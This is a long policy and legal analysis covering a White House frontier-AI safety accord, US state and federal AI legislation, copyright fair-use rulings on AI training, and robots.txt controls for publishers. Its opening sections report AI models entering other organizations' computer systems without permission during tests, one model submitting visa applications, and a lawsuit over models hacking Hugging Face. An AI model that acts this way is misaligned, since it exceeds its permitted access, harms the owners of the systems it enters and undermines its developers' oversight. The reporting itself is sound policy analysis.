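On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, and the other five companies were Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now wants the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

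The companies were under pressure because AI models had accessed outside computer systems during tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The commitment is about a page long, apart from the signatures, and describes four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

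1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend). This covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the company also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
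4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The agreement is a non-binding public commitment. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The people involved disagree about what should follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a beginning. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read as treating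 the job as done.

A company that breaks its promise might still face legal consequences, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit could be an easy target, but it would be punished for misleading people, not for releasing a dangerous model. Duball observed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC.

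### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within about a week, the task force made its first move, telling AI companies to report rogue behavior and correct it immediately after one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

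The charter the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

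Emil Michael, a defense official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Joint Commitment. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late reports, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. For now, the task force mostly supervises a non-binding commitment, though it can embarrass companies that break it and ask agencies with legal powers to step in.

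The September agreement had no timetable, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on one, with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it owns. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, as Stan reported.

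*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report saying the meeting "adds heft" to an accord that Semafor still called nonbinding. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Google has hired an auditor.

The companies must hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will use, which is a little odd. This could work well if an auditor comments on a draft and the company improves it. It could also lead an auditor to help design controls that it later has to judge. American law limits this double role for financial auditors, but the Joint Commitment has no such rule.

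### How the commitment compares with FARO

The Joint Commitment resembles the early stage of Google's proposal in that outside auditors check company procedures, but it has no regulator to receive their reports.

| | FARO, as Google proposes it | Joint Commitment, with the December deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Independent auditors check each year whether a company followed its own safety framework | An external auditor or evaluator checks whether controls work as intended; no date for finishing |
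| Standard-setter | Each company at first, later FARO with help from federal experts | Each company, while the signatories meet to develop common standards |
| Supervisor | A federal agency with a veto over FARO | A committee of each company's own board; the task force follows progress |
| Sanctions | FARO could "enforce" safety measures, but Google names no penalties | None |
| Publication | Companies publish their frameworks; audit reports go to FARO in confidence | Reports go to the board committee; none of the four layers requires publication |

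The most important difference is who reads the audit. Suppose Aldine's auditor finds that too many employees can copy the model's weights. Under Google's design, FARO would learn of the problem and could compare Aldine with its competitors. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor would tell a committee of Aldine's directors, who have a duty to Aldine's shareholders. The committee might well insist on a repair, since a theft would be expensive, but it has less reason to worry about harms to other people.

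The commitment goes further than Google's June paper in two ways. The companies have agreed to monitor models "during training and deployment", which should include the purely internal models that Google's attestation would not cover. The commitment also covers alignment and unintended hacking, while Google's lists of dangerous abilities concentrate on what people might do with a model.

The external auditor's task, as written, is also broader. An auditor who asked whether Aldine's biology test was "operating as intended" might fail it even though it passed the procedural audit, because Aldine intended the test to detect dangerous models and it missed one. But an auditor could also take the phrase to mean only that the test ran on schedule. The December deadlines leave each company to write its own minimum standards, so the company has a lot of influence over how the auditor reads the phrase.

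Several parts of Google's proposal therefore exist in voluntary form, or will if the companies keep their promises. The government can see some models early, outside audits are due to begin, and companies are working on common standards. Google has also promised to hire an auditor, a commitment it did not make in June.

The system lacks the parts that would give it authority. No outside body can require a developer to join, punish it or collect its audit reports, and no agency can veto the companies' standards. There is also no public test of which models count as frontier, and no agreement with other countries to recognize American checks. Developers outside the six, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have not signed the Joint Commitment.

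### State laws and Congress

Google wants the federal government to lead on AI risks to national security. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state regulators cannot see. A model released in one state is also usually available in all of them, so if several states required different tests before release, developers would have to pass every test or withhold the model from part of the country.

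The laws that bind frontier developers today come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and generally to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws mostly require disclosure and reporting, and neither requires a state license for new models.

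A million dollars is very little to Google, but SB 53 does let California penalize the company for breaking its published safety framework. Nobody can penalize Google simply for breaking the Joint Commitment. Plaintiffs in a class action over OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face also cite SB 53 to argue that a model's autonomy does not excuse its developer, according to Duball. The law's compute threshold, the problem McCandlish of Anthropic pointed out, may hinder their argument.

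Trump has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying laws to challenge and linked that process to federal grants. The following month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI that SB 53 could conflict with.

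Congress could override the states, but earlier attempts have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. States have kept legislating since then, though Duball reports that their newer efforts focus on chatbots and automated decisions.

Google's case for federal leadership would be much stronger if FARO already existed with legal force, because Congress would then be replacing one set of binding rules with another. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 while federal oversight remained voluntary, the legal duty to follow a safety framework would be reduced to a promise. SB 53 offers a model for avoiding this, because it lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of the reports SB 53 requires.

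Members of Congress have written several bills that would create federal duties:

- The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, includes transparency rules and security testing for frontier models. The definition of an affiliate in the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* extends to companies connected through intermediaries, which could make it harder to avoid the rules by moving a model to a subsidiary.
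- The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on the day Google published its white paper, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce would pass the most serious to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
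- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

Moran's bill would legally require some of the reporting that the task force's system is meant to request from companies. It would also involve Congress, which has no guaranteed access to the reports companies make to the White House.

At the end of September, Duball said Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that agreement was "elusive". Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. By then New York's law should be in effect, and the task force will have about six weeks left.

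## Whether training on public web pages is fair use

Google argues that copyright law should be left alone because training on public web pages is both "transformative" and "non-expressive". In the white paper, it compares this training to an art student visiting a gallery and coming away inspired. Google writes that such training "should remain protected" as fair use in the United States and under text-and-data-mining exceptions abroad, then drops the "should" in the next sentence and says the use "is legally protected".

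Fair use is a defense. A company that copies a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless the copying was fair, and judges decide that case by case. The Copyright Act tells them to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work (a novel gets more protection than a timetable);
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
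4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together, and the first and fourth usually matter most.

Under the first factor, courts consider whether a use is transformative. A transformative use adds something new, with a different purpose or character from the original, as a parody does. The Supreme Court narrowed the idea in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. It held that giving a photograph a new meaning was not enough when a magazine used Warhol's portrait for much the same purpose as the photograph.

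Lawyers call copying "non-expressive" when a machine only extracts information about the words and nobody reads them for what they express. The term does not appear in the statute. Google won the leading case. It scanned more than 20 million library books so that people could search them and see short snippets, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use. Google had copied whole books, but people could not read a whole book through the search tool.

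### Rulings on AI training

Three authors, led by Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over the books it had used to build Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had.

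The piracy ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over damages, which can range from $750 a work to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For the roughly 480,000 books in the eventual settlement, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a little over $3,000 a book. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. Because of the settlement, no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training.

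Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same San Francisco courthouse, ruled for Meta against 13 authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria found the use highly transformative and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), but they had no useful evidence of it. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, Llama reproduced no more than 50 words of any of their books.

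Chhabria nevertheless gave future plaintiffs a better argument than these authors had made. A model trained on romance novels might write thousands of new ones without copying a sentence. If those novels crowd out human authors, Chhabria reasoned, the original copying has harmed the market for their work. He expected this theory, called market dilution, to defeat fair use in many cases. In June 2026 the 13 authors asked for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different answers (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

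The third case is older and involves a much simpler kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in judges' opinions. A start-up called Ross wanted to build a competitor. Thomson Reuters argued that it refused Ross a license and that Ross then obtained the material through a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. The contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, labeled by how well they answered the question. Thousands of the questions came from headnotes. Ross trained its search engine on the memos, but the engine showed users only passages from the opinions, which anyone may copy.

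Judge Stephanos Bibas had refused to decide fair use without a jury, as Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) recounts. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls it the first American decision on fair use and AI training data. Here is how the three judges assessed the factors:

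| Which side the factor favored | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision. Ross's lawyer had told the judges in June that the decision brought into question "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which a company that wanted to compete directly with Westlaw had used Westlaw's material for a highly similar purpose.

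### What appeals courts have settled

Appeals courts have settled very little. Ross is the first copyright dispute over AI training that a US appeals court has heard, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In those courts, training is not automatically fair use, and a company may not take a rival's editorial work to build a direct substitute.

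Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* applies to other cases. Madigan, of a group that represents copyright owners, argues that it should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice. The judges made a point of saying that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

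No US appeals court has decided whether training a model like Gemini is fair use, and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the general question as unsettled on 5 November. The next important decision will probably come in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a large group of cases against OpenAI. The companies have asked for summary judgment on fair use, a ruling without a trial. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, calls these cases the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the matter. Any appeal would go to the court that decided the Google Books case.

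None of the lawsuits over Google's AI training has produced a ruling on whether that training was fair use. The main class action, by authors and visual artists, was still at a procedural stage in October, when seven textbook authors wanted to join and lead their own subclass. Google and the plaintiffs' lead lawyers opposed them, PayAuthors reported. In another case, a judge ruled in June that a group of writers would have to sue Google and five other AI companies separately (Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*).

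In July, publishers filed a further class action alleging that Google trained Gemini on works they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). Google could lose that case and still be right about public web pages, because the publishers had supplied the books for other purposes. Anthropic's and Meta's victories also concerned books rather than web pages. A judge might find it easier to excuse copying a news article that its owner had put online for free, since no piracy is involved and news is more factual than fiction. But a pirated novel on an open website is also "publicly available", and Google does not exclude it in the white paper.

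### Google's argument in four premises

Google argues its case in a few sentences. Spelled out, with the second premise supplied, it runs:

1. Training does not show anyone the expression in the works it copies.
2. The finished model does not replace those works in the market.
3. A machine that learns from published work is doing what human students have always done.
4. If a model does produce a copy, the owner can have that copy taken down.

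If all four claims are true, a court has little reason to object to training. Each is partly true, but the second and third are much weaker than Google suggests.

**The first premise, that no expression reaches the public, is mostly true for ordinary users.** Models do sometimes memorize their training data. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained them with unusual prompts, such as the opening lines of the article. Developers also filter outputs, and Anthropic's filters helped its case before Judge Alsup.

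The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, objected on different grounds in a May 2025 report on AI training. It wrote that a language model learns how people choose and arrange words, which is the expressive part of writing, and then uses what it has learned to produce more writing. On this view, the training is expressive even if nobody ever sees the original. Google could answer that a model may learn style, grammar and facts because copyright does not protect them. That is a good answer, but it only explains why the model's output is lawful, and Google still has to justify the copying done to train the model.

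The Ross decision suggests that the first premise, the absence of visible copying, helps a developer but does not decide the case. Ross's engine never displayed a headnote and wrote nothing of its own, so its use was less expressive than Gemini's. Ross still lost because it was building a substitute.

**For most news, training alone does little to replace the original.** If Gemini trains on the small-town newspaper's report that the council will close the swimming pool, the news will be months old by the time the new model comes out, and hardly anyone will ask the model about it instead of buying the paper. Chhabria thought an AI that could report current events accurately might badly damage the news business, but a model needs grounding to report them accurately.

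Pages that stay useful for years are more likely to lose readers to a model. A model can explain how to remove a wine stain from its training alone, without a search or a link to a source. If thousands of household-advice sites lose their readers this way, their owners have a plausible claim of market dilution. Google would reply that copyright protects a work from being copied but has never protected its author from competition. On this argument, a cookery writer is allowed to learn from other authors' books even if her own book then puts those authors out of business.

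Chhabria responded that the statute refers to the effect of the *use*, and the use here is copying millions of works to make a machine that competes with them. I think most lawyers would concede that he has the better reading of the words, but the theory is difficult to prove. A copyright owner would have to separate the harm from copying protected pages from the harm the same model would have done if Google had trained it only on licensed and out-of-copyright text.

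Google's position weakens considerably if courts count lost fees for training licenses as harm, because every unpaid use costs the owner a fee. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count them. Counting them would be circular, since an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. Bibas did count the potential market for AI training data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

Judge Stein in New York could rule as Bibas did. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York held that Texaco's scientists could not freely photocopy journal articles, partly because a workable system for buying licenses already existed. In its brief to Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a similar licensing market now exists for AI, and cites deals such as Amazon's with the New York Times and OpenAI's with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer. Some of these deals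 also cover showing articles in AI answers, so they are weaker evidence of a market for training alone.

The gallery comparison appeals to a sound intuition that nobody owns an idea or a style, and that everyone who makes things has learned from other people's work. Alsup used a version of it when he compared the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers.

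Copyright does not restrict looking at a painting, and a memory is not a copy in the legal sense, so the art student needs no defense. A company that trains a model has to make actual copies, which is why it needs fair use. A closer comparison would be a student who photographed every painting in the gallery and used the photographs to build a machine that painted. The Copyright Office made a similar point about libraries, saying that a student could not justify copying every book in one as fair use on the grounds that the copies were for study.

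Scale also matters, because a student who becomes a painter may produce a few hundred pictures in a lifetime, while a model can serve hundreds of millions of people at once. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison largely for that reason. Scale alone does not rule out fair use, as Google might point out, because the courts allowed it to copy 20 million books. But the search tool for those books did not write new ones. The gallery comparison is a reason to let people learn from a work, but it does not establish that a company may copy the work to build a commercial product.

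**Notice and takedown.** Google wants copyright owners to report infringing outputs through the systems that websites already have. Under a 1998 law, a musician who finds a pirated copy of their song on YouTube sends a notice identifying it, and YouTube removes it to keep its protection from lawsuits. This should work reasonably well for an AI-generated picture or book that someone has published.

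Removing copied material after a complaint works badly for a private chat. Suppose 20,000 people ask a chatbot about the pool, and one answer in a thousand reproduces most of the newspaper's article. Twenty people have read a copy, but the newspaper hasn't seen any of those answers, and Google has no page to remove. If somebody complains, Google can block that passage in future answers. The legal protection is also uncertain, because it covers material that users store on a service, and here the chatbot wrote the answer.

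Google opposes filters that try to judge whether an output is "too similar" to an earlier work. This is reasonable, since they would block parodies and lawful quotations along with copies. But without filters, copyright owners have to find close paraphrases themselves, and they usually cannot see them. Takedown requests also don't address dilution, because there may be no infringing output to report.

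The Copyright Office concluded that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office placed research and analysis that does not reproduce the works in its outputs at one end of the range, and commercial training on vast numbers of works to make competing content, especially with pirated copies, at the other. Courts do not have to follow the report, but it describes American law at the end of 2026 more accurately than "legally protected" does.

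### Exceptions in other countries

Text and data mining is the use of computers to find patterns in large amounts of material. Several countries have copyright exceptions for it, and those exceptions differ more than Google's brief mention suggests.

The European Union permits text and data mining for any purpose, but owners can refuse mining other than for scientific research by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form. Japan permits uses that are not meant to let people enjoy the thoughts or feelings in a work, unless the use would unreasonably harm the owner. Japan's rule is the closest match to Google's "non-expressive" use. Singapore permits commercial analysis by anyone with lawful access to the material, and contracts cannot remove that right. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

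The European rule differs from Google's American position. In the white paper, Google presents the control it gives website owners as something "responsible model developers" should offer. In the EU, a valid refusal removes the exception, so the developer needs permission.

It is also uncertain whether these exceptions cover a model that has memorized material mined to train it. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model and that the mining exception did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

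### Why grounding is a harder case for Google

Google does not say in the white paper whether grounding would need permission, and its arguments for training carry over poorly.

When a chatbot tells a resident that the pool is closing, the information comes from one identifiable newspaper article and reaches the resident the same day. It also serves the newspaper's own purpose of telling residents about the pool. The chatbot's answer can substitute for the article in a way that a model trained on billions of pages does not.

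The appeals court in New York decided a similar case in 2018. The company TVEyes recorded television around the clock and let its clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges accepted that the search had a somewhat transformative purpose, but they ruled for Fox News because TVEyes delivered the programs themselves and took money that Fox could have earned from licenses.

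The Copyright Office applied much the same reasoning to AI. It considered grounding less likely than training to be transformative when it produces a summary or shortened version of a retrieved work, such as a news article, instead of a link. A group of publishers, including Condé Nast and the Atlantic, claimed that summaries from the AI company Cohere infringed their copyright by substituting for their articles. In November 2025 a New York judge found the claim plausible and let it go ahead, without deciding whether the summaries infringed.

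Google has a strong reply because copyright does not protect facts. An answer that the council voted to close the pool, with the date, uses only facts. Google might not need fair use for such an answer, but it would still have to justify copying the article into the model's input. It could compare that copy to the ones it makes for search, especially if the answer is short and has a prominent link. Whether grounding is lawful will therefore depend heavily on how long the answers are and how closely they follow the source.

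### An investigation, a recipe and a breaking story

Suppose a newspaper spends eight months investigating a council's land sale and publishes the article for subscribers only. Like many publishers, it lets Google's crawler read the full text so that people can find the article in search. It is unclear whether Google would call this article "publicly available". If it does, training on the article looks less like fair use than training on a free page, because the newspaper gave Google access only for search. Bypassing the paywall would be harder to defend, and might break a separate law against circumventing digital locks.

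For grounding, an answer that says the land went to a cousin takes only a fact, however hard that fact was to discover. Retelling the investigation at length, in the newspaper's order and with its best quotations, is much riskier. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against the *Nation* magazine for printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoirs, because it had taken the part readers most wanted.

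Copyright does not protect a recipe's list of ingredients, and it usually does not protect plain instructions, but it does protect the photographs and any personal story published with them. Google therefore has a strong legal position on both training and grounding for recipes, provided that the model does not reproduce the photographs or the story. Because readers come for the ingredients and method, a recipe site may lose more visits than a newspaper and have a weaker legal claim.

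When a newspaper reports that a bridge has collapsed, the story is worth little by evening. Training an AI model on the report months later therefore does the newspaper little harm, but an AI answer five minutes after publication could take most of the story's value. The answer needs only the facts, though, and copyright lets anyone repeat those immediately. Some American states recognize a claim against a competitor for taking "hot news". The claim dates from a 1918 Supreme Court case, but federal judges have since made it very narrow.

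So copyright doesn't reliably protect the publishers that lose money. It protects the investigation best when the AI answer is long and close to the original wording. It offers little protection to the recipe site or the newspaper with the bridge story, even if both lose most of their readers.

### Paying for what is behind a lock

Google describes its deals for non-public content as "paying for access to and delivery of" the material. This wording is consistent with its view that it needs no license to train on public pages. Even if fair use permits copying, nobody has to give Google a private archive, so Google has to pay for access.

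The deals may still hurt Google in court. A copyright owner can use them as evidence that AI companies buy content for training, which supports the claim that a licensing market exists. Google would answer that it is paying for access, not permission. That is a good answer if the contracts only provide for delivery of the files, but not if they also grant the right to train on the material, because Google would then be paying for permission too.

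The distinction also gives publishers an odd incentive to close their archives to the public. Under Google's rule, a newspaper earns nothing when Google trains on an open archive, but it could sell access if the archive were closed.

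## What a website can refuse

In the white paper, Google recommends "choice and control" for website owners. This depends on robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Google claims such controls "enable markets to work and allocate value where appropriate".

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994, mostly to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. The small-town newspaper that reported the closing of the swimming pool could use it to stay in Google Search and refuse Google-Extended:

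```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Each group names a crawler and lists the rules for it. A slash on its own means every page on the site. A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file first, finds the group that names it and follows those rules. If two rules match the same page, the longer one applies, so the newspaper could add "Allow: /press-kit/" to the second group and let Google train only on its press releases. But the file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it gets the page like any other visitor.

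Google-Extended is unusual because no crawler has that name. Google explains in its crawler documentation that it fetches pages under its existing names and uses the label only "in a control capacity". Googlebot downloads the pool story whether or not the second group is there, and the label limits what Google does with the copy afterwards. The newspaper's server logs would look the same if Google ignored the label, so the newspaper has to trust Google to follow it.

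Using robots.txt to control how content is used stretches the file beyond its original purpose. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that a new Google video describes robots.txt as a standard for crawling, not for how anyone uses the content.

### What happens to the pool story

In ordinary search results, nothing changes, including the story's ranking.

Google leaves the story out when it trains future Gemini models. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, the label also limits training of the models that write AI answers inside Search. Google's practice seems to have been different in May 2025, when Eli Collins of Google DeepMind confirmed, in the US government's antitrust case over search, that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. Lawyers also produced a document showing that opt-outs had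 removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one set of training data, so Google DeepMind, at least, was acting on them.

When a resident asks the Gemini app about the pool, the answer does not draw on the newspaper's page. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the same applies in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. Gemini can still answer from the council's website or a rival's report, and link to them.

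The label does not affect AI summaries within Google Search. These include AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. A resident who types the same question into Google Search may therefore read a two-sentence summary of the article that the newspaper withheld from the Gemini app. This is a large gap, since AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

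### Google's controls in late 2026

For a long time, the only way to keep a page's text out of AI Overviews and still appear in Search was to limit its snippet, the short preview under a search result. A site can do this with a tag in the page or with an X-Robots-Tag instruction that its server sends with the page. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that these controls also apply to AI Overviews.

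In June 2026 Google began testing a separate switch for AI features in Search, which Britain's competition authority now requires it to offer in Britain. The switch is in Search Console, Google's free service for website owners. It reached some American accounts in July, but Google still offers it only to a subset of owners. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* that Google listed the new switch alongside the snippet tags when it revised its main guide to these options in October.

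| Control | What it stops | What it costs in visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Nothing in Search; no links from Gemini answers |
| nosnippet | Text previews in Search, and use of the page's text in AI Overviews | The ordinary result loses its description, which probably costs clicks |
| max-snippet and data-nosnippet | Previews beyond a set length, or of passages the owner marks | A shorter or less informative preview |
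| Search generative AI control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | No visits from those features, and possibly fewer from Top Stories |
| noindex | Any appearance in Google Search | All visits from Google Search |

A site owner can apply the new switch to a single folder by registering that folder in Search Console and giving it a different setting from the rest of the site. A newspaper that kept its investigations in one folder could withhold them from AI Overviews and leave its routine news in. It could not easily do this for one article that unexpectedly became valuable, because a change takes several days to work. Google has until March 2027 to provide controls for individual pages in Britain.

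Even then, an excluded page can be useful to Google's AI features, since Google says it may keep using the site's content to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages.

### When a refusal is worth something

Google does not explain how a text file makes a market work. Presumably it reasons that if an owner can refuse, a company that wants the content has to offer something for it, and the two can agree on a price. That works only if the refusal covers the valuable use, crawlers obey it, the owner can afford to refuse, and the refusal has some effect on content the company already has.

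Google-Extended gives publishers little control over the more valuable use of their work, which is answering questions about recent events. Google can easily train a model without one old story, but an answer about the pool that same week has to come from the newspaper or someone else who was at the meeting. Most people will see that answer in Search, which Google-Extended does not cover.

The label also covers grounding in the Gemini app. Unless a contract overrides the label, a publisher that uses it to block training until Google pays a fee also blocks grounding, which is one of the uses Google might pay for.

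The new switch covers AI answers in Search, but opting out hurts a site. Google warns that content from other sites will still appear there and "may appear similar to yours". Suppose ten local outlets report that a bridge has collapsed and one of them opts out. Google writes much the same summary from the other nine, and the outlet that opted out loses its link. If all ten refused together, Google would struggle to write the summary, but each outlet does better by staying in while the others refuse. An outlet with an exclusive is in a stronger position, at least until its rivals repeat the facts.

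John Shehata, the founder of NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, thinks that a site using the switch will probably also vanish from Top Stories carousels that appear inside AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* describes NewzDash data on how often this placement occurs. Among the trending American news searches where Google showed a Top Stories carousel, 15.5% had it inside an AI Overview. Google has not confirmed Shehata's prediction, and NewzDash had not published its sample sizes.

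Publishers cannot work out for themselves how many readers Google's AI features bring them. When the article appeared, Google's report on those features showed impressions (how often a publisher's pages appeared) but not clicks. A newspaper might learn that AI Overviews had shown its pages 200,000 times in a month without knowing whether that brought 200 readers or 10,000.

Some evidence from outside Google suggests that blocking AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman compared news publishers before and after they blocked AI crawlers, using publishers that had not blocked them as a control group (*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, 2025). Among large publishers, blocking was associated with a 23% fall in total traffic and a 14% fall in visits by people. Publishers choose when to block, so some of the fall may have other causes.

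### Do crawlers obey?

Google says its common crawlers always obey robots.txt when they crawl automatically. Its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, on the reasoning that a person asked for the page. Google's *Changelog* (2026) says that one such fetcher, Google-Agent, was added in March to browse websites for AI agents at a user's request. So if a resident told an agent to read the pool story and report back, the newspaper's robots.txt file would not stop it.

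On other companies, Brooker cites a publishing executive who told Press Gazette that AI companies had ignored robots.txt and scraped the executive's site more than 12 million times in three months, or about 130,000 requests a day. But this is one executive's account of one site, and the total does not show how many of those requests broke a rule.

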